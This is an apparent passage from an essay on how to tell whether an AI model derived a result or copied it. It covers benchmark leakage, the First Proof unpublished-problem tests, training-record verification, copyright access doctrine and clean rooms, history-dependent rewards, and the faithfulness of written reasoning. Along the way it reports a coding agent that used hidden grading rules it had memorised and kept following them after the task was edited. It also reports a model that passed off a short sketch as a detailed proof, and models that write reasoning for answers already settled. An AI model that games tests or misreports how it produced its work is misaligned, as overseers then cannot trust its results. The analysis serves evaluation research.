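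Experiments by Bordt and colleagues suggest how often a model answers a question correctly only because it has seen it before. One of their small models got 42% of unseen questions right and 48% of the questions it had seen four times. If the two sets were equally hard and exposure never turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model would have gotten about seven in eight of those seen questions right without exposure, counting only the ones it answered correctly. It got 96% of the questions it had seen 144 times right, and under the same assumptions, fewer than half of those correct answers would have been right without exposure.

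An examiner can sometimes show that a model is relying on a remembered answer by changing the problem so that the answer no longer fits. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit in which Kimi K3.1, a coding agent, stated grading rules from a hidden test that nobody had given it. When the auditors edited a task to contradict one of the rules, the agent kept following the old rule. For Ada's theorem, the examiner could start the sum at 3 instead of 1, so the first *n* terms total *n*² + 2*n*. A model that still answers *n*² is probably reciting. One that gets the new total right may have worked out the original proof, or it may be adapting one it read, as Ben would.

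## Evidence from outside the agent: records and controlled conditions

An examiner who can get no further with Ben can still go to the library and ask whether he borrowed the book. The second premise covers only tests of the agent, so it doesn't stop her. If Ada and Ben are both in state *s*, any answer to any question is equally likely from either of them. But a loan record, *K*, is not part of *s*, and its likelihood ratio

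$$\frac{P(K \mid s, \text{derived})}{P(K \mid s, \text{studied})}$$

can be far from 1.

Suppose four in five people who learned the proof from the book borrowed the library's copy, and one in 50 of those who derived it had borrowed the book first. If the examiner starts from even odds and finds a loan, the probability that the borrower derived the proof drops to about 2%. If she finds no loan, the probability of derivation rises to only about 83%, because Ben could have bought the book or read a friend's copy. Records are usually better at showing that someone met a solution than at showing that they never did. To show that an agent never met one, it helps to set limits, before the agent starts, on what it can reach.

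### Records are present states too

Someone might object that the argument applies to the library as much as to Ben, because the loan record is also just a present state of the library's computer. The same entry could be there because Ben borrowed the book or because a clerk mistyped a name.

No record is infallible, but it is much harder for two histories to leave the whole world in the same state than to leave one agent in the same state. In "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" (1979), the philosopher David Lewis argued that events typically leave many separate traces. He imagined President Nixon pressing the button for a nuclear strike and a tiny miracle stopping the signal in the wire. No missile flies, but the press leaves a fingerprint on the button, a click on a tape recording, and light carrying the image out of the window. To make the world look as if Nixon had never pressed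 the button, someone would have to remove all of these traces.

Lewis thought that many of these traces would each be enough, given the laws of nature, to fix what had happened. That seems too strong, since people can plant fingerprints. Carol Cleland, who applied the idea to geology and palaeontology, relies on less. On her account, traces are common enough that scientists can reasonably search for a "smoking gun", a trace that one hypothesis explains much better than its rivals do. Derek Turner replied that nature also destroys traces, and gave the colours of dinosaurs as an example of something we might never know. (Within a few years, palaeontologists were inferring some of those colours from pigment structures in fossil feathers.)

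To pass for a discoverer, Ben would have to reach Ada's state and also delete the library's record of his loan, persuade the friend who saw him reading to keep quiet, and produce a notebook that looks old. Suppose the library record, the friend's account and the notebook each give a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of derivation. If they are independent given Ben's history, the combined ratio is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. If the friend is only repeating what the librarian told her, her account and the library record count as one piece of evidence, and the combined ratio is 5 × 5 = 25.

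An AI company's run log, internal dashboard and published report may not be independent evidence, because all three may come from one server that the company controls. A log kept by a website the agent visited would be more independent. But computers constantly overwrite their memory, so a machine may leave fewer stray traces than a person pressing a button does, unless someone decides in advance to keep them.

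### Problems that nobody has published

One way to rule out copying is to ask for a solution that isn't available anywhere. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved in their research but not yet published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that AI systems are now so good at searching the literature that it is hard to separate their ability to solve problems from their ability to find existing solutions.

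For the first batch, in February 2026, the mathematicians released ten questions whose answers had never appeared online, in talks or in any other public forum. They posted their own solutions in encrypted form and made them readable about a week later. Nobody could copy from the encrypted files, and because the files were dated, anyone who read them later could see that the mathematicians had not taken their solutions from the AI answers people posted during that week.

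The project has tightened its controls since then:

| | First batch, February 2026 | Second batch, May–June 2026 | Third batch, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the AI systems | Anyone who wanted to | The organisers | The organisers |
| Human help | Not checked | None after the start | None after the start |
| Grading | Informal discussion | About 30 expert referees | About 30 expert referees |
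| Problems solved by at least one system | No official count | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In the first batch, human help was hard to rule out. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI as saying it ran its model with "limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. The people who made these suggestions did not have the answers, so they were not a source in the way Ben's book was, but recognising which attempt is worth pursuing may be the hardest step in a proof.

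The mathematicians had also tried their questions on commercial models before the release. They turned off the setting that let the companies train on their chats, but knew Google would still keep the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked contributors to discuss their problems with AI systems only through a service that retained no data. These trials also helped them find published solutions they had missed. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model's search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly.

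The organisers then ran four systems themselves, each on a newly rented machine, with a 24-hour limit and no further interaction. They published the logs with the solutions and described the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed".

First Proof (2026) reports that the best system in the third batch, ProofCouncil, solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. ProofCouncil is a *harness*, software that calls AI models many times to split up a problem and check the work. Its builders used Astra among other models. The systems are very unlikely to have copied finished solutions, because the contributors had not published any.

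### The solution is new, but the idea may not be

A problem can have no published solution even though its hardest step is in print. For example, the best AI answer to Tamara Kolda's question in the first batch was better than her own and contained an insight she had not had. She then searched for the insight and found the main idea in an existing paper, though she could not be sure this was the only source. Martin Hairer had once put a very short sketch of the proof for his question on his homepage. One model quoted the sketch and claimed it was a detailed proof.

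Richard Schwartz's problem in the second batch was a variant of a problem about paper Möbius bands that had taken him about four years to solve. Before the test, he wrote that a system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his published proof was relevant and translate it. He added that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his.

Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof. One followed the paper line by line in places. It used his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited him. The mathematics alone would be weaker evidence of copying, since two people may find the same natural route to a proof but are much less likely to choose the same four letters.

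Schwartz named the paper and described its strategy in writing before anyone ran the systems. This makes his prediction more useful as evidence, because a referee who has already seen a solution can always find some earlier paper that it resembles.

The second batch also has better candidates for solutions that the systems worked out themselves. For a problem about random processes, one system gave a correct proof by an approach that differed from the contributors' and impressed the referees. On another problem, ProofCouncil missed what the contributors considered their main insight, a connection to a known conjecture, but proved a family of cases that appeared to be new. Neither system seems likely to have copied its whole argument, though parts may have come from the literature.

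The controls did not prevent the systems from consulting sources. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that three of the five systems in the third batch, including the two best, had web search turned on. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how useful the systems are to mathematicians, who also consult sources. But deciding which steps a system worked out itself requires a list of what it read. The systems' own citations are a poor substitute, because referees judged them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) provides the systems' logs, so others can look for sources that the systems did not cite.

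Each problem also stops being useful as a test once its solution is public. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a later study that reused problems from the project and gave its agents web search. The experimenters had to block GitHub and the First Proof website, then check which sites the agents had visited. Blocking sites will not help with future models trained on the solutions.

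### Training text with a date

Another way to rule out a source is to use a model whose training text ends before the source existed. Abouzaid and colleagues mention in their first paper that the RealMath test takes its questions only from papers posted after the training cutoff of the models being tested. Another test, FrontierMath, keeps most of its questions private, but OpenAI, which trains its own models, has access to some of the problems and solutions.

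A group at the University of Zurich trained a family of models called Ranke-4B on historical text, including one version whose training text stops at 1913. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be strong evidence that the model worked out the theory itself, because nobody had published it by 1911.

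Such a test could still go wrong in two ways. First, an archive of old books may contain modern introductions or misdated scans, and one page about curved space could spoil the result. Second, the person asking the questions knows the answer and may hint at it. If she asks the model whether gravity might be a matter of geometry, she has given away much of the solution, as Ada's friend did by saying "Try making squares."

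The dividing line can also be much more recent. Suppose people have just developed a better way of training AI, and a tester asks four models to invent one that works as well. Two of the models were trained on data that doesn't include the human method, and their inventions give only a small part of its improvement. The other two are newer, with the method in their training data, and they do better.

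She can't tell from the newer models' scores how much they would have worked out for themselves. They may have done better because they knew about the method or because they are more capable in general. To separate the two, she would need a version of the same model trained without any text about the method.

The older models' result is smaller, but it is easier to interpret. Whatever they achieved, they did not get there by copying that method.

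### Who found the enzyme system?

Nobody set up such controls before Anthropic's search for new enzyme systems, so people now dispute what information could have reached the model. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They collected more than 200,000 enzymes of a certain kind, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One agent noticed a long array of repeats beside the gene for one of these enzymes. Anthropic says its people only supplied the initial prompt and did the later laboratory work.

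Mario Rodríguez Mestre used Claude extensively during his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, and his private account held drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems. He told CNN that Anthropic had "essentially the same finding". In late September, Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* reported that he had worked on the system for four years and suspected that the discovery had drawn on his work. Recul recounts that by October he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he could not demonstrate it. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

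Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, The New York Times reported in September. If both statements are true, Mestre's account was not the source, but they would not show that the agents worked without expert guidance. Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that Anthropic's paper has six authors, four of whom are senior molecular biologists.

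The similarity of the two findings is weak evidence of copying, because both groups were looking at viruses and any competent search may find the repeats if they are really there. A shared mistake would be stronger evidence, but outsiders can't look for one while Mestre's work is unpublished.

Dated drafts could show when Mestre had the finding. A list of Claude's training data could show whether his conversations were in it, and access logs could show whether anyone at Anthropic had opened them. The full prompts would show how much direction the biologists gave. Anthropic holds nearly all of these records except the drafts, so for now outsiders have to take its word for much of what they would want to check. Questioning Claude would help very little, since a model can use what it learned in training without being able to identify the source.

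### Logs of the work

The AI counterpart of Ada's notebook is a log of the model's attempts, and companies do not always publish one. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 42% came with a complete computer-checked proof. Only ten (less than 3%) came with the prompts OpenAI had used, and only those ten had a summary of the model's attempts.

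Readers can therefore check whether many of these results are correct, but very little about how the model arrived at them. Even for the ten, the summary is compressed and comes from the company. It could leave out a web page or a hint without affecting whether the proof is correct.

A complete log would include, in order, every prompt, every page the model opened and every attempt. If the key idea appears in an attempt before the model has opened any page that contains it, the model did not take the idea from those pages. The model may still have learned the idea in training, and checking that requires another kind of record.

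### Records of training

In 2021, Hengrui Jia, Mohammad Yaghini and colleagues proposed *proof-of-learning*, a way for a developer to show that it did the work of training a model. It could settle a dispute between a company and a thief who copied its weights, because only the company has a history of the training run.

During training, the developer regularly saves the weights. It also records the settings, the order of the examples, and a *hash* of the data, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. To check the log, a verifier takes these steps:

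1. She tests whether the starting weights look like fresh random numbers. If the developer started from an existing model, she asks for that model's log too.
2. She picks some stretches of the run, for example those in which the weights changed most.
3. She repeats each stretch from its saved weights and checks that the result matches the next ones, within the noise of the hardware.

Picking the largest changes makes sense if she suspects a thief, because someone who has only the final weights must invent a path to them from random numbers, and that path may need a large jump. But Rui Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a thief could use less computing than honest training takes to construct a log that passes these checks.

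Repeating a sample of training steps is a much worse way to find out whether a model read one proof. Suppose that a run has a million steps and the verifier repeats 300 of them at random. If the developer falsified 1% of the steps, the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. But Ben's book might have appeared in a single step. If the developer replaced only that step, the verifier has a 0.03% chance of repeating it. Choosing the steps that changed the model most would help only if the proof caused one of those changes.

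Cryptography can, in principle, verify every step of a calculation. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove, without revealing its data, that it carried out a calculation correctly. The developer first publishes a code that commits it to a particular dataset, then proves that training on that dataset produces the released weights. *zkUnlearner*, the 2025 paper whose definition of forging appeared earlier, adapts this to unlearning. Its method marks each piece of data with a 0 or a 1, and the developer proves that everything marked 0 had no influence on the calculation. Such proofs take far more computing than the training itself, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

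Even a flawless proof of this kind shows only that the listed data *could* have produced the weights. Thudi and colleagues found that, because forging is possible, even the full sequence of weights from a training run cannot formally prove that an item was absent from the training data. But current forging methods rarely match the weights to within hardware noise, so a careful log is still good evidence.

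Timing can make a training record better evidence. If the developer commits to its data before training, and a public lottery then determines the starting weights and the order of the batches, the developer can't choose replacement batches to fit the result. To forge the record, it would have to find a dataset that works under an order it doesn't yet know. *zkUnlearner* also includes defences against known forging methods.

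But the examiner can't just check whether one particular file was in the data, because the proof may be in another book in different words, or in a lecture transcript that describes the counters without stating the theorem. She has to search the data for anything that reveals the hard step, and Kolda's experience shows that even an expert may not know what to search for. For reward training, the log should also contain the model's own attempts, so the examiner could find the first successful one and check what the model had read before it.

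### Access and similarity in court

Copyright courts have long had to decide whether someone copied a work when comparing the works isn't enough to tell, as with the two identical poems. Because witnesses to copying are rare, US courts let a plaintiff prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the earlier work and that the two works are similar in ways that suggest copying. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a federal appeals court said that without evidence of access, the similarities must be so striking that they rule out independent creation.

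In *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), Ronald Selle claimed that the Bee Gees had copied "How Deep Is Your Love" from one of his songs. The songs were similar enough to persuade a jury. But Selle had performed his song only two or three times around Chicago and sent it to eleven music companies, most of which had returned it. The trial judge set the verdict aside and the appeals court agreed, because there was too little evidence that the Bee Gees could have heard Selle's song. The Bee Gees also had a tape of themselves working on their song, a record similar to Ada's notebook.

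George Harrison had a weaker case on access to the earlier song. The judge in the "My Sweet Lord" case noted that "He's So Fine" was number 12 in the British charts on a day in June 1963 when a Beatles song was number one. He also found that both songs repeat one short musical phrase and then another, with the same unusual grace note at the same point in the second phrase. Harrison honestly believed the song was his own, but he was still liable because the law did not require intent.

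Referees in First Proof's second batch reasoned the same way. Two solutions to a logic problem closely resembled published work by Dan Turetsky but did not cite it. One referee thought it "reasonably likely" that the system knew of that work, partly because the problem shared keywords with the title of Turetsky's paper, so a search would easily have found it.

However, access is becoming less informative. For years, federal courts in the western United States required less similarity to prove copying when the evidence of access was stronger. The Ninth Circuit abandoned that rule in 2020, in a case about Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven", partly because so much material is now available online. A language model trained on a large part of the web has had access to almost everything. Learning that it had access to a particular proof therefore barely changes the odds that it copied, and the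 judgment has to rest almost entirely on similarity.

Copyright also protects the expression of an idea but not the idea. If Ben explains the square of counters in his own words, he infringes nobody's copyright, but he still did not originate the proof. A court can therefore find that a text is not a copy without settling whether the writer originated the idea.

### Clean rooms

Software companies can produce evidence of independence before anyone sues. In *clean-room development*, one team studies an existing program and writes a description of what it does. A lawyer checks that the description contains none of the protected code. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from the description. The company keeps a record of everything that passes between the teams. In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies used this method to write software that worked like the built-in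 software of the IBM PC.

The second team writes its own code but doesn't necessarily come up with the ideas behind it. If the description includes "arrange the counters in a square", the team has already been given the hard step. So a clean room for proofs would have to give the second team the problem and nothing about the method.

A clean room can also show how much similarity to expect when nobody copies. In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), Intel accused NEC of copying its *microcode*, the low-level instructions inside a processor. NEC had an engineer write a new version without seeing Intel's. The new version resembled Intel's in some of the same ways as NEC's original, and the judge took this as strong evidence that those similarities came from the hardware rather than from copying.

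An examiner could do the same with AI systems, for example by giving Schwartz's problem to a model that has no web access and was trained only on text from before his paper appeared. If the model also chose the labels B, T, D and H, the match would be much less suspicious. If it never chose them in a hundred attempts, the case for copying would be stronger.

In 2026, a dispute arose over code rewritten by someone who knew the original. Chardet is a widely used Python library that detects which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim wrote the original and released it under a licence that places conditions on modified versions. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained it for more than a decade, rewrote it completely with Claude and released the new version under a licence with far fewer conditions. Pilgrim objected that this was not a clean-room rewrite because Blanchard knew the old code thoroughly.

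Blanchard agreed that he knew the old code, but argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure that the new code does not derive from the old. He said he had started from an empty project and told Claude not to base its work on the old code. He also ran a plagiarism detector, which found less than 2% similarity between the new version and earlier ones.

That figure is good evidence that the rewrite does not reproduce the old code line by line. It is much weaker evidence that Blanchard and Claude worked out the methods independently, because someone who understands a program can rewrite it in a different form, just as Ben can rephrase the proof. Claude had very probably seen chardet in training too, since the code had been public for years, and starting in an empty project folder does not remove what a model has already learned. A real clean room would have needed a model trained without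 chardet, working for someone who had never read it.

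## What knowing the origin is wanted for

Clean rooms, sealed questions and complete logs take a lot of trouble. Someone might object that they aren't worth it, because if Ada and Ben are now exactly alike, nothing important separates them. Whether the objection is right depends on why someone wants to know where the proof came from.

### Future ability

If Ada and Ben are in the same state *s*, no test can tell them apart, but they also have the same chance of solving any new problem. An employer who needs new theorems proved therefore has no reason to care which of them found the old one.

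In practice the employer knows only part of anyone's state, so the fact that someone found one proof is some evidence that they can find another. But she can get more direct evidence by setting new problems.

Teachers are in a similar position. Richardson and colleagues cite research in which students with unrestricted use of a generative AI tool did better than their peers while they had it and worse without it. A teacher who worries about this can set a new exercise without the tool. She doesn't have to establish who did last month's homework unless she also wants to mark it.

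### Achievement

Marks and prizes reward what people have done. The philosopher Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product, such as standing on top of a mountain, need not have any value in itself, but the process must be difficult for the person doing it. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for Jim, who has one arm, though not for most people. Reaching the summit of Everest by helicopter is hardly an achievement. The process must also be competent, which excludes success through hopelessly confused efforts but leaves room for luck, which helped in the development of penicillin.

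Ben spent hours mastering the proof, which is not quite like taking a helicopter, so on this account learning it may be an achievement of his own. A prize for finding the proof should still go to Ada. Conversely, a professional mathematician who sees the square of counters at a glance has originated the proof without achieving much, because it was easy for her.

Bradford argues that difficulty can make an activity better because difficult activities exercise the will, and exercising characteristically human capacities is good in itself. One objection is that washing clothes by hand would then be a valuable achievement. Bradford accepts that it has some value, but points out that we usually have better things to achieve. Working out a proof that is in every textbook is no stranger than baking your own bread when you could easily buy better.

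This explanation does not easily apply to a language model. We can establish that a model originated a proof without deciding whether it has a will to exercise. A designer who thinks the model's reasoning is worth having for its own sake needs another argument.

### Responsibility

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's past affects their moral responsibility for what they do now. Harry Frankfurt held that if someone acts wholeheartedly on a desire that fits the rest of his psychology, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Mele (2025) quotes this remark in *Moral Responsibility* and argues against it.

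Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* retells one of Mele's best-known cases, which concerns two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day and enjoys almost all of it. Beth has decided after years of reflection that other things matter more. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's, and Beth then stays late to review a manuscript. In the relevant respects, she is now just like Ann. On Frankfurt's view, she is as responsible for her evening's work as Ann would be, but many people feel that she is not.

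John Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that responsibility requires a particular kind of past. On their view, people become responsible by coming to see themselves as agents and as fair targets for praise and blame, and they must base this view of themselves on suitable evidence. If that evidence has to include the results of earlier actions, nobody can be responsible for their first action.

Mele is reluctant to go that far. He imagines Athena, who appears by magic as a mature adult, much like Swampman. She might be responsible for the first thing she does. He also imagines Phil, who believes that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons change Phil's mind overnight, and the next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does. Mele doubts that most readers would deny Phil credit just because surgeons gave him his new opinion. So Mele requires only that a person *not* have a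 history like Beth's.

Cyr takes a position in between, that Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript but less so than Ann. Everyone starts life with a character they did not choose, yet people become responsible for things. If those unchosen values don't rule out responsibility, Beth's shouldn't either. But she is less responsible than Ann because she had less control over becoming the person she is.

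This dispute is about actions that people perform now, such as explaining the proof to a child. Nobody brainwashed Ben, so even Mele has no reason to treat him differently from Ada when they do that. Finding the proof, however, was a past action, and Frankfurt ties responsibility to a person's state at the time of the action. Ben was not finding anything when Ada was moving her counters around, so one can agree with Frankfurt and still deny Ben credit for finding the proof. Cyr notes that Frankfurt's side can make a similar distinction between the two philosophers, since only Ann is responsible for having the character she acts from.

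### Justified belief

Suppose that at ninety Ada and Ben remember that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², but have forgotten why. Their friend Carl is just as sure, but he originally guessed it. All three are now in the same state. Are they equally justified in believing it?

*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) describes *Current Time-Slice* theories, on which the justification of a belief depends only on what is true of the believer at the time. On such a theory, Ada, Ben and Carl must be equally justified. Goldman instead defends a *Historical* theory, on which a belief is justified if it was produced by reliable processes, meaning processes that tend to lead to true beliefs. Reasoning and memory can only be as good as what goes into them, so the beliefs they start from must be justified too. Ada's reasoning and Ben's textbook were both reliable, and memory preserved the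 result, so Ada and Ben are still justified, unlike Carl, although neither can now say why.

Goldman's example of Nelson shows why truth is not enough to justify a belief. Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. His belief could not have been false, since mathematical truths are necessary, but it isn't justified. Critics might reply that some beliefs need no history to be justified, such as belief in a simple logical truth that one just sees. Goldman answers that even seeing it is a mental process, though a very fast one.

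So if Goldman is right, a belief's history matters to whether it is justified, but this distinguishes only Carl from the other two and gives no reason to treat Ada and Ben differently. Someone who wants to know whether to trust Ben's belief should ask how good his book was.

Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, draws a related distinction between having a good reason for a belief and believing it *for* that reason, which requires that the reason cause the belief. Ben might be able to recite the whole proof but believe the theorem only because his teacher told him it was true. Similarly, a language model's written reasoning may support its answer without having produced it.

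### When two solvers agree

The past also matters to anyone who wants a second opinion. Suppose two solvers answer a question to which "yes" and "no" are equally likely in advance. Each is right 80% of the time, and both say "yes". If they worked independently, the probability that the answer is "yes" is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 0.94$$

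If one solver copied the other, the second answer adds no evidence, and the probability that the shared answer is right is 0.80. The chance of error is more than three times what it would be if they had worked independently, even though their answers are the same in both cases and their present states may be too.

Solvers can also be partly independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two solvers are wrong together. If each has an error rate of *p* and their errors have a correlation of ρ, it becomes

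$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With *p* = 0.2, both are wrong with probability 0.04 + 0.16ρ and both are right with probability 0.64 + 0.16ρ. If this holds whichever answer is true, the value of their agreement falls as the correlation rises:

| Correlation between errors | Probability that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 94% |
| 0.25 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
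| 0.75 | 83% |
| 1 (always wrong together) | 80% |

Language models can make the same mistakes without exchanging messages, perhaps because they learned from much the same text. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. When the researchers used one method to read the models' judgements from their activations, choosing models from different developers' families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

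Using more accurate models does not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that their errors are more strongly correlated. On one large set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some of that correlation may come from unlikely events, which can make all forecasts miss in the same direction, rather than from shared training. Debate between similar models doesn't make them independent either. Richardson and colleagues report that it adds little to a simple majority vote.

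One can detect some shared errors without knowing the models' histories or the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask models whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and separately whether it is larger. If two models say yes to both, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

A second opinion should be independent of the first, but the person giving it need not have worked out the answer. Two people who look up the answer in unrelated, reliable books still confirm each other. A second opinion matters much less if someone can check a complete proof.

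### Rewarding the course of events

A designer who tells an agent to work out a proof itself is specifying how the agent should produce it. She may have had one of the purposes above in mind, but whether the agent complied depends on how it got the proof, even if a copied one would have served her just as well.

If she trains the agent with a reward *R* that depends only on its final state, Ada and Ben both receive *R*(*s*). Making *R* more sophisticated cannot help, because it still assigns the same number to the same state. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, and that the agent succeeds 60% of the time when it derives a proof and 95% of the time when it looks one up. The expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.95, so training will favour looking proofs up.

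The reward therefore has to depend on how the agent got there. In the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, as *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) explains, the reward depends on the current state and action. Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove extended the model in 1996 to rewards that depend on the whole history. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) writes Γ(*i*) for the sequence of states up to stage *i*, and defines the value of a way of acting as

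$$V = \mathrm{E}\left[\sum_i \beta^i R(\Gamma(i))\right]$$

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, and β, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Unlike in the usual model, *R* applies to a sequence of states, not just the last one.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) gives a simple example in which an agent moves around a map and earns a reward for reaching treasure, depending on whether it has a key. The recorded state contains only the agent's position, so two agents standing on the treasure look identical. Only their earlier movements show which of them picked up the key.

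The designer can give the reward a small memory. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a device with a limited number of internal states. It moves between them as events occur, and its state determines what the agent earns. The designer's machine could start in a state called "clean" and switch permanently to "exposed" if the agent opens a page containing a proof. A correct proof would earn 1 in the clean state and 0 in the exposed state. The expected rewards are then 0.6 for deriving and 0 for looking up, even if the agent writes the same last line. Such a machine can't distinguish every pair of histories, because its memory is finite. For example, it can't keep an unlimited count of how often the agent has visited a page.

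Rewarding good actions one at a time would not always work. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward for individual states and actions. One example is based on XOR, which means "one or the other but not both". Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and should turn left in one and right in the other, in either order. Left-right earns more than left-left only if turning right in the second room earns more than turning left, but right-left earns more than right-right only if turning right there earns less. No fixed rewards for each turn can meet both conditions, but a reward for the second turn that depends on the first can.

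A trainer is better placed than an examiner to use such rewards, because she can watch the whole run as it happens. She still has to recognise a page that gives away the hard step, and her reward machine cannot detect a proof that the model learned before the run began.

### Supervising the steps

Developers already reward models for more than their final answers. The research organisation Ought (2022) argued that it is better to supervise process than outcomes. In a *process-based* system, people divide the task into parts they can understand and supervise the reasoning directly, whereas in an *outcome-based* system they judge only the final result. Ought preferred process-based systems because they work for tasks such as long-range forecasting, where no outcome is available to learn from, and because they have less opportunity to game the measure of success.

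*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the reward for process as a sum over the steps $z_1$ to $z_T$ of a solution to problem *x*:

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t})$$

Each score $r_t$ can depend on all the steps so far, so this is also a reward defined over a history. The training program can use it to identify which steps went wrong, which it can't do with a single mark for the answer. But step-by-step scores are harder to collect, and a model can more easily exploit them if they measure the wrong thing. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which a model rewarded only for its answers can rely on memorised patterns, while one rewarded for its steps may write needlessly long solutions.

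Supervising the steps of a solution is becoming easier. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model to find errors in mathematical solutions, using only 3,200 examples labelled by their final outcome. The model scored 77.7 out of 100 on a standard test of this ability.

However, these supervisors mostly check whether each step is correct, so a copied proof would get full marks, just as it passes formal verification. To reward an agent for working out the proof itself, the supervisor would have to determine where each step came from, which the text of the step may not show.

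### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text records how the model found its answer, using two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. At points throughout the written reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, and asked another model to judge from the text so far.

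On fairly easy questions that mainly tested recall, the first two methods could often predict the answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. The model was writing as if it were still working out an answer it had already settled on. On hard science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal state moved towards the answer together. GPT-OSS still showed a gap between the two on hard questions, though a smaller one than on easy questions.

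Probes can mislead, though. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined a small model just before it mentioned a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle. Their probe could identify the candidate the model was about to name 97% of the time, but the eventual answer only 22% of the time, which was close to chance. So a probe may detect the next name in the text rather than a decision. But when Han and colleagues tested another model on general-knowledge questions similar to Boppana and colleagues' easy ones, the final answer was easier to read than the next name. Boppana and colleagues' result for easy questions probably stands, also because forcing the model to answer early doesn't depend on a probe.

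If a model gives its answer early, that shows the written reasoning did not produce the answer. The model may still have worked it out before writing anything, rather than taking it from a source.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured whether individual steps in a model's reasoning mattered by restarting the model 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one solution, the model twice wrote, in similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first time made no difference. The second time, it found a wrong sign, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

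The important steps were hard to identify from the text alone. Even models trained to do this reached only 10–20% of the best achievable score on correct solutions, compared with about half on incorrect ones. Anyone who rewards steps for looking important may therefore reward many that had no effect.

Restarting the model may reveal more about origin. Du and colleagues asked a small model who was in the wrong in everyday disputes. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer. When the prompt included an expert's supposed opinion, only 15% did. The hint had largely settled the answer before the reasoning began, as if Ben had looked at the back of the book before writing out his working.

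But a step can be essential to a derivation and still leave the odds unchanged, because the model would have taken it every time. A model that can reliably derive Ada's theorem will reach *n*² from almost every restart, and so will a model that remembers the answer.
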